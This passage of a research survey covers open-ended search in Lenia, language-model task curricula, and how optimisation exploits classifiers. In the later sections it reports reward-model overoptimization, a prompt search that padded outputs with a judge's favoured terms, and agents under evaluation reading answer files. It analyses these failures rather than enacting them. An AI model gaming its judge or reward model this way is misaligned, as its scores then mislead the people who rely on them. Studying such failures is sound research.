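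Reinke, Etcheverry and Oudeyer automated the search in *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems* (2019). They used a goal exploration process, which sets its own targets instead of taking them from a user. In Lenia, they described each result with an autoencoder trained on the patterns. Later researchers report that a version that learned this description during the search was about as efficient as one with a pretrained description. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) relates goal exploration to novelty search and reports that researchers have also used it in physics and chemistry.

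Five years later, Faldor and Cully applied quality-diversity search to Lenia in *Toward Artificial Open-Ended Evolution within Lenia using Quality-Diversity* (2024). Their system, Leniabreeder, looks for solitons, patterns that stay in one piece and sustain themselves, because most of what a random search finds soon explodes or evaporates. One version uses MAP-Elites, with niches defined by properties such as mass and speed. The other uses AURORA, so no one has to choose the properties.

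Kumar and colleagues doubt that an autoencoder trained only on images from one substrate will learn the differences people care about, because its training images are too alike. They also point out that such a model can't take a text prompt. Both points favour CLIP, but they compared CLIP only with DINOv2 and pixels. Including an autoencoder trained on Lenia would have tested the first objection directly. It might even be better at telling apart two gliders that CLIP, trained on captioned internet pictures, would treat as the same.

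### Ranking by several objectives

A learned description can also support several goals at once. In *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking*, Lorantos and Spector (2025) scored each Leniabreeder pattern in three ways. For a pattern with descriptions *z*₁ to *zₙ* at successive moments and an average description *z̄*, the scores were:

- stability, −(1/*n*) × [|*z*₁ − *z̄*| + … + |*zₙ* − *z̄*|], which is highest when the pattern hardly changes;
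- distinctiveness, the distance between *z̄* and the average for all patterns;
- sparsity, minus the sum of *e*^(−*d*²/2*σ*²) over the archive, where *d* is the distance to each archived pattern and *σ* sets how far away a pattern still counts as a neighbour.

The first score alone would favour patterns that do nothing, while the other two alone would favour those that explode or dissipate. Lorantos and Spector combined the three scores using domination, which requires no weights. One pattern dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Suppose pattern A scores 5, 2 and 2, B scores 3, 4 and 3, and C scores 2, 3 and 1. B dominates C, but neither A nor B dominates the other, so A and B share the top rank.

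Lorantos and Spector compared this ranking with stability alone, in 50 runs of 2,500 generations each. Average mass rose by 0.73% and the variance of the learned descriptions by 0.91%, while complexity, measured by compressed file size, fell by 1.06%. They report that all three differences were statistically significant and take them as evidence of better exploration.

Differences this small can be statistically significant without mattering much. Each final archive held up to 1,024 patterns, which gave the experiment a lot of data for detecting them. The fall in complexity is also hard to interpret. The researchers attribute it to a more modular structure and less pointless complication, but a rise could just as easily have been interpreted as progress. Both versions also used AURORA, which, as the researchers acknowledge, already encouraged variety, so the extra scores had little to add.

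### Letting a second model choose the next target

ASAL's likeness search stops being useful once it has matched the user's phrase. Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, added a second model to supply new phrases. In their method, ASAL++, the loop starts with a phrase from a person, such as "a caterpillar". The program:

1. searches Lenia for a world that matches the phrase, using CLIP as before;
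2. gives a video of the result to Gemma-3, a small model that handles images and text, and prompts it for a new target that differs from the past but leads to lifelike behaviour;
3. searches again for the new target, starting from the best settings found so far.

The researchers tested two versions from nine starting phrases, with eight rounds per run and 2,000 search steps per round. In the first version, the world must match only the newest phrase. In the second, it must match each phrase so far in order, and Gemma-3 receives the full list when proposing the next one.

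Each world's score was 1 minus the similarity of a frame to its closest earlier frame, so a higher score means more novelty within that world.

| | Newest phrase only | All phrases in order |
|---|---|---|
| Average score over all rounds | 0.052 | 0.049 |
| Average change from first to last round | +0.009 (±0.004) | +0.002 (±0.004) |
| Starting phrases with an increase | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

In the first version, the last world was usually a little more novel than the first, which came from ordinary ASAL, but with nine runs the evidence for an increase is borderline. The last world had also benefited from eight times as many search steps, which could explain any increase. Baid and colleagues found elsewhere that doubling the steps in a round from 2,000 to 4,000 gave a much better caterpillar. To separate the effect of new targets from that of extra searching, they would have needed to run ASAL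 on the original phrase for all 16,000 steps.

The score also measures change within one world, whereas new targets are meant to make successive worlds differ. The researchers judged that difference from the pictures. When each world had to match only the newest phrase, the worlds jumped from one form to another. In one run, a purple glider appeared in the first round and was gone by the second. The sequence made more sense when each world had to match all the phrases in order. In one such run, a microbe was followed by clusters of microbes and then by clusters that moved.

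Passing on the whole history also made the targets more repetitive. In a run that began with "a flower", Gemma-3 repeated the word "fragment" in the last four rounds, even though its instructions described the earlier phrases as niches it had already explored. Each new phrase also had less influence than the last (the eighth counted for only one-eighth of the score), so some runs stopped changing.

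Gemma-3 also tended to return to biology. For example, after "a pepperoni pizza", it proposed "pulsating bioluminescence". Baid and colleagues suspect that its training data link images of Lenia with texts about cells. If so, the model's new targets for the search come mainly from the subject that the images already suggest.

Prompting Gemma-3 several times in each round produced branching histories instead of a single line, and the branches differed visibly after a few rounds. For one tree, the researchers added conditions suggested by another language model, such as "high energy" or "low energy". This made the branches more varied but took more computing. By contrast, the model that replaces Picbreeder's visitors in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* chooses among existing images instead of describing what should come next.

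### Which tasks are worth learning

The same problem arises when the search is for tasks rather than worlds. A reinforcement learning agent can always find something new to practise, but much of it is trivial. Once it can put a fork on a table, it could spend years learning to put the fork in slightly different places. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) used a language model to decide which tasks were interesting enough to practise. They reasoned that such models have learned from a vast amount of text in which people write about what interests or bores them.

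OMNI measures learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success rate on each task. A task that the agent always fails or always completes shows no progress, so OMNI rarely chooses it. The language model then receives a list of tasks the agent does well and labels other tasks as interesting or boring. OMNI multiplies the chance of choosing a boring task by 0.001.

For example, suppose "collect seven wood" has a learning-progress weight of 0.4 and "make a stone pickaxe" has 0.2. The agent would practise collecting wood two-thirds of the time based on learning progress alone. If the model labels collecting wood as boring, its weight drops to 0.0004, and the agent practises making the pickaxe more than 99% of the time.

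Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in three environments. Crafter is a two-dimensional game of gathering materials and making tools. The researchers chose 15 of its tasks as interesting. They then added 90 boring tasks that repeated these with different numbers, and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. BabyAI is a grid world with 1,364 tasks, such as going to a ball or opening a door. AI2-THOR is a simulated kitchen with an unlimited number of possible tasks.

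| Environment | Tasks chosen at random | Learning progress only | Learning progress and language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting tasks learned (of 15) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks learned (of 105) | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI, tasks learned (of 1,364) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR, tasks learned | 0 | 2 | 13 |

The figures are medians of ten runs. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time in Crafter and BabyAI, or at least 60% in AI2-THOR. In Crafter, the agent even learned more of the boring tasks when the program discouraged it from practising them. This makes sense because an agent that becomes good at collecting wood needs little extra practice to collect seven pieces.

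The middle column is the useful control in Crafter and BabyAI, because OMNI adds only the language model's labels there. In both environments, OMNI also performed almost as well as a version with an ideal judge that the researchers had designed. However, the researchers had decided in advance what counted as boring in Crafter. The model learned their distinction from examples in its prompt, and it also did well when the boring tasks were combinations or rewordings of the interesting ones. These experiments did not test whether it would agree with people on less obvious cases.

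The kitchen result is weaker evidence about interestingness, because GPT-4 proposed the tasks for OMNI while the other two methods drew on randomly generated ones. Many of the random tasks, such as long sequences of unrelated actions, were too difficult. GPT-4 may have helped mainly by proposing tasks the agent could learn.

### Checking new programs against old ones

OMNI-EPIC extends this idea to tasks written as computer programs. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had language models write both the simulated world and the reward for acting in it. The system keeps an archive of tasks the agent has learned and tasks it has failed. To make a new one, the program:

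1. picks a task from the archive at random and retrieves the tasks most similar to it;
2. gives these to a language model, which describes a new task that should be interesting and learnable;
3. has a language model turn the description into Python code, with up to five attempts to fix errors;
4. compares the new task with its nearest neighbours in the archive, using a language model to decide whether it is interestingly different;
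5. trains an agent on the task if it passes, and otherwise discards it.

If the agent succeeds, the program adds the task to the archive. If the agent fails, a language model revises the task, for instance by making the obstacles easier. After too many failures, the program archives the task as failed.

The fourth step combines the two kinds of novelty measure. An embedding finds the few earlier tasks most likely to be duplicates, and the language model then judges whether the differences matter. An embedding alone would need a fixed distance at which a task counted as new. A language model can accept a small code change that creates a different challenge, such as making a bridge move, and reject a large change that only alters the scenery. Faldor and colleagues also reason that evaluating a proposal is often easier for a model than coming up with one.

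They tested the system with a simple simulated robot. In one run of 200 rounds, they skipped training and assumed the agent could learn every task. The system started with three tasks without moving objects and later generated moving platforms, levers and games in which the robot had to kick a ball past obstacles. In a shorter run with training, the agent learned 16 tasks and failed six, and the check rejected only one.

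To find out which parts mattered, the researchers compared the full system with two reduced versions. One had no archive, and the other left the request for interesting tasks out of the prompts and skipped the final check. They used an embedding of each task to place it on a two-dimensional grid, then counted the cells each version filled. The full system filled significantly more cells than either reduced version.

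That result supports both the archive and the judgement of interestingness, but each version was run only three times. If each run counts as one observation, even a complete separation between two versions would happen by chance one time in ten. The second comparison also removed the prompt for interesting tasks and the check together. Since the check rejected only one task in the shorter run, most of the benefit may have come from the prompt.

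The other measure, from five runs with training, counted tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard, that the agent eventually solved and that a language model labelled interesting. The full system again did significantly better, and its count was still rising when the runs ended. However, language-model judgements of interestingness both shaped the full system's search and helped to score the results, so the version that searched without them was at a disadvantage.

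Faldor and colleagues asked 50 people whether the agent had completed its tasks, and their answers agreed with the system's automatic check 72.7% of the time. But neither OMNI-EPIC's central claim, that its tasks are interesting, nor ASAL's claim to match human ideas of variety has been tested with a held-out group of people.

These task searches put less optimisation pressure on the judge than ASAL did. ASAL's likeness search evaluated 160,000 candidates for each phrase and kept moving towards whatever raised the CLIP score. OMNI-EPIC's final check only accepted or rejected finished proposals, and the model that wrote them did not train on the verdicts. Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to show faults once a search optimises against it. They warn that if a task generator learned to produce tasks the judge approves, the judge might stop being a good guide to what is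 interesting.

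## How search exploits the classifier

In most of the face and leaf searches described earlier, the detector accepted the final image but the researchers did not. This is classifier exploitation, in which the classifier's score rises without a matching rise in the quality it is meant to measure.

### Telling exploitation from other failures

A search can also disappoint when the classifier has made no error. The encoding may be unable to produce the target, as the ASAL researchers suspected when Lenia failed to match a phrase. The user may also have asked for the wrong class. Someone who wants a picture that suggests autumn might ask for "leaf" and get an accurate leaf that doesn't suggest autumn.

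A held-out evaluator, which can be a person or a second model, helps to tell these cases apart.

| What went wrong | Classifier's score | Held-out evaluator: is it a leaf? | User: is it what I wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encoding can't draw a leaf | stays low | no | no |
| The search exploited the classifier | rises | no | no |
| "Leaf" was the wrong request | rises | yes | no |

A low score may mean that the encoding can't produce images the classifier recognises, or only that the search was too short. One way to check is to run the classifier on images that the encoding has already produced and that people recognise. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune did this for CPPNs, using Picbreeder images that users had named. The classifier's top label was often related to the name the user had given the image. CPPNs can therefore produce at least some images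 that both people and the classifier recognise, so the encoding alone can't explain why a search finds none.

Asking people "What is this?" is a stricter test than naming the class for them, as the survey on evolved 3D objects did, because the name reveals part of the answer.

### Fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues had hoped their search would produce recognisable pictures. They used two classifiers: LeNet, which reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and AlexNet, which classifies ImageNet images. MAP-Elites again kept the best image for each class. They ran the search with both CPPNs and a direct encoding, which stores every pixel separately and starts from random noise. In the direct encoding, each pixel value initially had a 10% chance of mutating, and this rate halved every 1,000 generations.

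| Classifier | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The researchers also measured AlexNet's confidence on 50,000 real photographs. The median was 60.3% overall and 86.7% for photographs it classified correctly. A typical CPPN image scored about as high as a correctly classified photograph, so a confidence threshold would not have separated the two.

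The claim that people could not recognise the images is based on the researchers' own judgement. They note that some images do resemble their class, including a strawberry, a bagel and a computer keyboard. The 88.11% therefore includes some real successes.

Many of the other images share isolated features with their class. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" combines the orange of the animal with the blue of water. Several images repeat one feature many times, and removing some copies often lowered AlexNet's confidence slightly. Separate runs found different patterns for the same class, so AlexNet had more than one weakness per class.

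The search reached lower scores for dogs and cats, which ImageNet divides into many breeds, and the researchers offer two explanations. AlexNet may have learned these animals better because it saw so many examples of them. Or the search may have struggled to find an image that scored as a Japanese spaniel without also scoring as a Blenheim spaniel, since softmax makes similar classes compete for confidence. If the second explanation is right, the low scores don't show that the classifier was better at judging dogs.

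The large gap between the two encodings depended on the length of the search. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the AlexNet experiment and got median scores of 90.81% with CPPNs and 25.89% with direct encoding, close to the original figures. When they raised the limit for direct encoding from 8,000 to 50,000 attempts per class, its median rose to 99.91%, even though its images look like static.

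### Other networks as a check

A second classifier is the easiest held-out evaluator to use, provided that it doesn't make the same errors as the first. To test whether it does, Nguyen and colleagues trained two copies of the same ImageNet network from different random starting weights, evolved images with one and showed them to the other. On average, the second copy gave 64.4% of the images the same top label as the first copy had, but only 6.1% of the images got at least 99% confidence from both.

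A network with a different design was a better check. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the images evolved with GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet matched AlexNet on 17.3% of those evolved with AlexNet. Labels chosen at random from 1,000 classes would match about 0.1% of the time, so even these two networks share many errors. But discarding every image on which they differed would have removed about four in five.

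That protection weakens once the second network helps guide the search. The researchers tested an ensemble of three networks, CaffeNet, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, and used their average confidence as the fitness. After 4,000 generations, the search had found images with an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes. An average that high requires at least 70% from every network, so these images fooled all three. The median over all classes was 65.2%, which is harder to interpret because two networks at 98% and a third at zero would produce about the same average. CaffeNet is also only a slight variant of AlexNet. An ensemble of three very different networks, with the lowest confidence as the fitness, would have been harder to exploit.

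### Retraining on the failures

The obvious remedy is to train the classifier on the images that fool it. Nguyen and colleagues added 6,000 fooling images to the MNIST training set as an eleventh class, trained a new network and evolved images against it. They then added 1,000 of the new fooling images and repeated the process until they had 15 networks. Median confidence in the evolved images fell to about 73% for the fourth network but returned to 99.15% for the fifteenth, even though about a quarter of the training images were fooling images by then.

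Retraining seemed to work much better on ImageNet. After the researchers added 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class contains, the median confidence that a new search reached fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The network's error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. The researchers suspect that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits.

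They then gave the retrained network 70 recognisable Picbreeder images, and it assigned 45 of them to the class for CPPN images. It had apparently learned to recognise CPPN images in general, not just the meaningless ones. This is useful for a security system that should reject every artificial image, but it is a problem for a search that draws with CPPNs. A network that rejected all such images would bring the median close to zero without being any better at telling a good butterfly from a bad one. The drop to 11.7% is therefore weak evidence that retraining produces a better fitness function.

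The drop was also much smaller when Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment.

| Classifier | CPPN images, before and after retraining | Directly encoded images, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81% → 83.97% | 99.91% → 99.72% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62% → 60.05% | 79.51% → 2.60% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48% → 75.42% | 99.49% → 99.95% |

They describe their retraining as fine-tuning, which adjusts a network that already knows its classes, whereas the 2014 team trained a new one for about ten days. This difference may explain why AlexNet improved so little here.

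The one large improvement, for ResNet-50 with direct encoding, did not extend to another search method. Gupta and colleagues' own method, which shares its name with the paper, starts from a black image and changes one random colour value at a time, keeping the change if confidence in the target class rises. This is an evolutionary search with a population of one. The retrained ResNet-50 had learned to reject the images the first search produced, but this method, given three times its usual number of attempts, found other errors and reached a median confidence of 99.72%.

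### Why meaningless images score highly

Nguyen and colleagues think the main cause is that these classifiers are discriminative. They learn boundaries between classes, and the region on one side of a boundary can be far larger than the part that contains real examples. Suppose 100 features describe an image, each on a scale from 0 to 10, and real leaves fall between 4 and 5 on every feature. Leaves then occupy one part in 10¹⁰⁰ of the space. If 1,000 classes divide the space equally, the region labelled "leaf" takes up one part in 1,000, so almost everything in it is not a leaf. The classifier's confidence can be very high far inside the region, as it was for the extreme items in the earlier example with two normal distributions.

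A generative model would also estimate *p*(*x*), how likely an image is to occur, so it could discount a confident label on an image that is nothing like a photograph. In 2014, no such model worked well enough on ImageNet for the researchers to try this.

Their other results fit the explanation. The stitching on the baseball separates baseballs from other things, so the image could score highly without the rest of the ball. The researchers also produced unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence by gradient ascent, which adjusts all the pixels at once to raise the score, so the weakness isn't specific to evolution. When they smoothed the images with penalties and blurring, recognisable parts of objects became easier to see and confidence fell slightly. Such penalties are a crude substitute for *p*(*x*), because they lower the score of images with fine noise, which photographs mostly lack.

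Discriminative features are a less satisfying explanation for directly encoded images, because people often can't find any feature of the class in them. These images may contain features that only the network can use, but calling such features "discriminative" then means little more than that they raise the score.

### Dots on a blank canvas

Embedding models provide a partial test, because a similarity score doesn't divide the space among labelled classes. *SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same one-change-at-a-time search to raise a white canvas's similarity to a target. The researchers tested OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and DINOv3, a newer relative of DINOv2 that also learned without labels or captions. After each search of 50,000 attempts, they checked whether the finished canvas was closer to its own target than to 999 others.

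| Model and target | Blank canvas | Finished canvas | Real photographs | Own target ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, name of a class | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 94.1% |
| OpenCLIP, captions of a photograph | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 87.6% |
| DINOv3, average of a class's photographs | −0.04 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 85.8% |

The middle three columns give average similarity to the target. For the class names, the search changed only about 440 of the canvas's 150,528 colour values, so the result looks like a white square with a few coloured dots. Yet OpenCLIP places it closer to "a photo of an Irish water spaniel", for instance, than real photographs of that breed are. Dots in random positions did not have this effect.

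DINOv3 learned no labelled classes, so dividing the space among such classes can't be the whole cause. A broader version of the explanation still fits, because none of these models estimates how likely an image is to occur, so their scores don't penalize an empty canvas.

Gupta and colleagues also gradually blended each finished canvas with a real photograph of its target. The similarity often dropped sharply midway through the blend and recovered near the photograph. If the dots were a faint version of the real features, adding the photograph should have raised the similarity from the start.

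CLIP also guided the triangle drawings, the superformula shapes and most of the ASAL searches. This experiment doesn't show that those searches exploited CLIP, because triangles and Lenia patterns don't allow control over individual dots. But it does mean that a high CLIP score is poor evidence that they didn't exploit it.

Newer classifiers can still be fooled. In the 2025 study, the search from a black image reached a median confidence of 98.02% on ResNet-50 while changing 1.25% of the image. On ViT-B/16, the newest of the three classifiers, it reached 99.61% and fooled the network for every class. Both designs were old by 2026, but ViT-B/16 was easier to fool than the two older classifiers, so greater accuracy on photographs had not made it more resistant.

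Some simple checks can detect such images. The dotted canvases transferred poorly between OpenCLIP and DINOv3, so either model could be used to check a search guided by the other. *FoCLIP* (2025) describes an even simpler test for images altered by a different kind of optimisation to raise their CLIP scores. Converting these images to greyscale lowered their scores by 63.2% on average, compared with 8.5% for the originals, and a detector based on this difference was up to 91% accurate. A person can still recognise a leaf in greyscale, so a large drop is suspicious. The test would probably become less useful if the search also had to score well in greyscale, just as GoogLeNet became a weaker safeguard after joining the ensemble.

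### Control scores for molecules

In drug design, a genome may be a molecule, and the classifier may predict whether the molecule acts on a particular protein. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, warn that such searches can fail in ways the usual performance measures miss. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, describe and repeat that paper's central experiment.

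The experiment splits a set of tested molecules into two halves and trains three models:

- the guiding model, trained on the first half, whose score serves as fitness;
- a model control, trained on the same half with a different random seed;
- a data control, trained on the second half.

Each model is a random forest, and its score is the share of its decision trees that vote "active". Renz and colleagues used three search methods, one of them a genetic algorithm. The guiding model's score kept rising, while the two control scores stayed far lower and sometimes fell. The researchers concluded that the searches were exploiting quirks of one model or one half of the data.

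Langevin and colleagues object that this conclusion assumes the three models agreed to begin with. They set aside some ordinary molecules before training and scored them with all three. On one dataset, the guiding model gave its highest-rated molecules scores between 0.5 and 0.6, but the data control scored the same molecules below 0.2. No search had produced these molecules, so search did not cause the disagreement. The datasets contained only 667 to 842 molecules each, with as few as 40 active ones, and very different models can easily fit so little data.

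The researchers then used the ordinary molecules to predict how far the control scores should lag behind the guiding score at each level of the guiding score. The lag during the searches stayed within the predicted range. They also built two tasks on which the models agreed well from the start, in one case by using more trees and requiring each tree's final groups to contain at least three training molecules. The lag almost disappeared on these tasks.

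This is a strong objection to treating every gap between two models as exploitation, but as Langevin and colleagues say, it doesn't rule exploitation out. They also changed the starting molecules, choosing ones similar to the training data instead of a random sample from a large database. Their success may therefore be due as much to the starting molecules as to the agreement between the models.

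Even when all three scores rose together, some of the molecules were useless. One method produced long chains with sulphur–sulphur bonds, which a chemist would reject at a glance. Models trained on similar data can give the same wrong answer, so their agreement can't replace a chemist's judgement. Some of these molecules might be active if anyone could make them, in which case the classifier's predictions were correct and the mistake was to select only for activity. Finding out would require laboratory tests.

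### When more selection makes results worse

The simplest kind of selection is best-of-*n*, in which a program generates *n* candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Even if scores are right on average, the winner will usually be worse than its score suggests, because selection favours errors that raise the score as well as real quality. Suppose a score is the sum of quality and error, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and equal variance. A candidate that scores 4 has an expected quality of only 2, and the other 2 comes from error. More selection still helps in this case, since a candidate that scores 6 has an expected quality of 3.

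Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that real searches can do worse than this. They studied reward models, which are preference models that score a language model's answers. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then selected answers by the smaller model's score and measured their quality with the larger one.

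At first, both scores rose. After enough selection, the smaller model's score continued to rise while the larger model's score fell. For best-of-*n*, the curve has a simple form:

true score = *d*(*α* − *βd*), where *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

The distance *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model would write unaided. The constant *α* sets how quickly selection helps at first, and *β* sets how quickly the benefit fades. With made-up values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, the curve gives these results:

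| Candidates (*n*) | Distance (*d*) | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, generating 60,000 candidates gives a worse result than generating ten. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it still fitted well when they tested it with up to 60,000. This is more convincing than a good fit to the data used to choose the formula.

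The researchers attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike the training data. If longer answers are usually better in that data, for example, the model may learn to reward length, and strong selection then produces answers that are far too long. The calculation with scores of 4 and 6 shows that independent random error can't explain the fall. Larger reward models and more training data delayed it. Models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

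Langevin and colleagues' explanation of the molecule results resembles the case of random error, in which selection exaggerates an existing disagreement. A search that moves well beyond known molecules also faces the second problem. Ordinary molecules can't be used to measure the size of that problem, because none have the scores that the search reaches.

The curves do not apply directly to evolution. Gao and colleagues tested best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning, whose curves differ slightly, but not evolutionary search. Best-of-1,000 can only return something that the generator produces about once in 1,000 attempts, whereas evolution builds each generation on the last. If every round kept the best of ten and the offspring inherited the whole improvement, ten rounds could in principle reach candidates as rare as one in 10¹⁰ after only 100 evaluations. The number of candidates a search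 has tried is therefore a poor guide to how strongly it has optimized the score.

Held-out control scores are a better guide, and Renz and colleagues suggest stopping the search when they stop rising. The data used for these scores can't also be used to train the guiding model, and Langevin and colleagues point out that small datasets have little data to spare. Gao and colleagues tried a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. They found that it had much the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the best quality their searches could reach.

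The problem persists with newer models. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a judge with 70 billion parameters and trained smaller models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They propose a revised law that closely fits their results across several model sizes and more than one selection method. Like the earlier study, theirs uses a model in place of people. If the judge and the smaller models share errors, the true decline could begin sooner than the curves suggest.

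### Language models as judges

Search can exploit a language-model judge even when the judge can output reasons for its scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that improved a prompt by mutating it and keeping the versions that a language-model judge scored highly. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain technical terms. The final prompt added a fixed introduction full of those terms to every explanation, which raised the score without improving the explanations. This is the same kind of result as the repeated buttons on the "remote control" that AlexNet rated highly.

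In other runs, the agents under evaluation could read the answers in files that contained earlier results. This is a different failure, because the judge may have scored the copied answers correctly.

The paper also reports that the judge agreed exactly with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 software projects its developers used to adjust its instructions. On the full set of 54 projects, agreement was 51.9%. Adjusting a judge is itself a search for a high score, and here the score came from only 15 examples. The agreement measured while tuning a judge can therefore be a poor estimate of how well it will perform as a fitness function.

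*Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) is more optimistic. It acknowledges that such judges have known biases, such as favouring longer answers or answers in certain positions in a list, and that their scores can be unstable. Its method, MADE, splits a vague task into specific requirements and has the judge check each one, which is meant to make selection steadier. That should help against random error, which sends a search in a different direction each time. It may do less against exploitation, because a judge can consistently reward the same empty phrase.

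## Updating the classifier while the search runs

Retraining a classifier once on the images that fooled it leaves other errors for the next search to find, so several researchers retrain it repeatedly. They evolve candidates, label the false positives as negative examples, retrain the classifier and evolve again. The same image can then score differently from one round to the next, which makes the fitness dynamic in the sense used in the 2024 survey by Correia and colleagues.

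### Two rounds of a toy case

*Experiments in Computational Aesthetics* (Machado, Romero and Manaris, 2007) explains the loop with an example in which two numbers, *x* and *y*, describe every image. Famous paintings lie close to (4, 3), and the images evolved so far lie close to (6, 4). A classifier can separate the two groups by accepting every image with an *x* of 5.5 or less.

In the first round, the search can move *x* well below 4, and the rule puts no limit on *y*. The search might end at (1, 10), far from both groups. The program adds the images from this round to the negative examples and retrains the classifier, which might now accept only values of *x* between 2.5 and 5.5.

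In the second round, an image at (1, 10) no longer scores well, so the classifier has improved. But the rule still ignores *y*, and the search might settle at (4, 10). The next classifier would have to limit *y* too. After enough rounds, the accepted region should shrink to a small area around the paintings. Machado and colleagues expect an "erratic, but certain convergence" as long as the search and the classifier can keep up with each other.

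This works only if the program keeps training the classifier on the old negatives. Suppose that, to save time, it trains the third classifier on only the paintings and the latest failures. The rule "accept a *y* of 6 or less" separates those perfectly, but it also accepts the images at (6, 4) that the program started with, which the classifier had earlier learned to reject. If the search now settles at (8, 3), the fourth classifier may limit only *x* again, which makes (4, 10) acceptable again. The two rules and the two kinds of image could alternate indefinitely, so that each round would look different from the one before even though the search had stopped finding anything new.

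Keeping every negative prevents that cycle, but the classifier can still learn to recognise the encoding. Suppose the encoding draws very smooth images, so that smoothness is 0.9 in every evolved image and 0.2 in every painting. The rule "accept a smoothness below 0.5" makes no mistakes on the training set, so the classifier can fit it without using *x* or *y*. Under that rule, an evolved image at (4, 3) scores no better than one at (1, 10), and the search can raise its score only by making images rougher, perhaps by adding noise.

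The way the loop assigns labels makes this more likely. In most of these experiments, the program labels every image it evolves as negative, instead of having a person check which ones the classifier wrongly accepted. A good evolved image then trains the classifier to reject similar images as much as a bad one does. Because the labels record where an image came from, the classifier learns about quality only to the extent that quality differs between the evolved images and the positive examples.

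### Eleven rounds against famous paintings

Machado and colleagues ran the loop with 3,322 paintings by artists such as Cézanne, Klee and Picasso. The first negatives were 3,500 random images from their program, which evolves mathematical expressions like those in the face and leaf searches. Each round evolved 50 images for 50 generations and added the resulting 2,500 images to the negatives.

The guiding network used 41 measurements of each image, such as its average colour and how well it compressed. It had one output for paintings, *O*₁, and one for evolved images, *O*₂, and the fitness was

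10 × [(1 + *O*₁ − *O*₂)/2]².

An image with outputs of 0.7 and 0.3 scores 4.9, and the researchers counted any image with a higher score as accepted. During training they ignored errors smaller than 0.3 to keep the outputs from all ending up close to 0 or 1, which would have left the search without intermediate scores.

The search beat every classifier. In the first round, its best image scored above 4.9 from the fourth generation on. In the eleventh round, the best image stayed below 0.5 for 15 generations, then jumped to 6.6 and finished at almost 10. Every round started from the same 50 images, so the starting images can't explain the differences between rounds.

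The researchers also tested the first and eleventh classifiers on images that neither had been trained on.

| Test images | Accepted by the first classifier | Accepted by the eleventh classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 paintings by other artists | 99.68% | 96.88% |
| 947 paintings from a web search | 96.41% | 90.92% |
| 278 images that users had bred with the same program and submitted as favourites | 17.99% | 10.07% |

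The last row is progress for Machado and colleagues, because they wanted the program to move away from its usual style. A search for pictures that people like would need the opposite result. The first classifier rejected four in five of the users' favourites, and the retrained one rejected nine in ten. Retraining had made the classifier better at recognising the program's images, including the good ones, much as it had made the ImageNet network better at recognising Picbreeder's.

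After the eleventh round, the researchers retrained six kinds of network on all the images. Training errors rose significantly for the kind that had guided the search and for two others that used some of the same 41 measurements, but did not rise for the three that also measured separate parts of each picture. The search had apparently found images that were hard to classify by the measurements used to guide it, but not by others. Retraining thus teaches a classifier mainly about the kinds of images the search has already found. The *SPOOF* tests of 2025 support this, since a network retrained on one search's fooling images remained easy to fool with a different search.

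### A larger run and a shrinking target

Correia, Machado and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the Mould*, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. They used 26,238 artworks, an equal number of random images as the first negatives, and 120 measurements per image. Each of the 13 rounds had 30 separate searches, each evolving 100 images for 50 generations. Within a search, the program stored an accepted image only if it differed enough from those already stored, and only stored images could join the negatives.

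| Round | Images accepted | Images added to the negatives | Searches with an accepted image, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38,283 | 30,110 | 30 |
| 2 | 1,426 | 250 | 22 |
| 5 | 366 | 57 | 10 |
| 6 | 1,105 | 433 | 21 |
| 8 | 191 | 31 | 7 |
| 10 | 692 | 62 | 20 |
| 13 | 842 | 352 | 17 |

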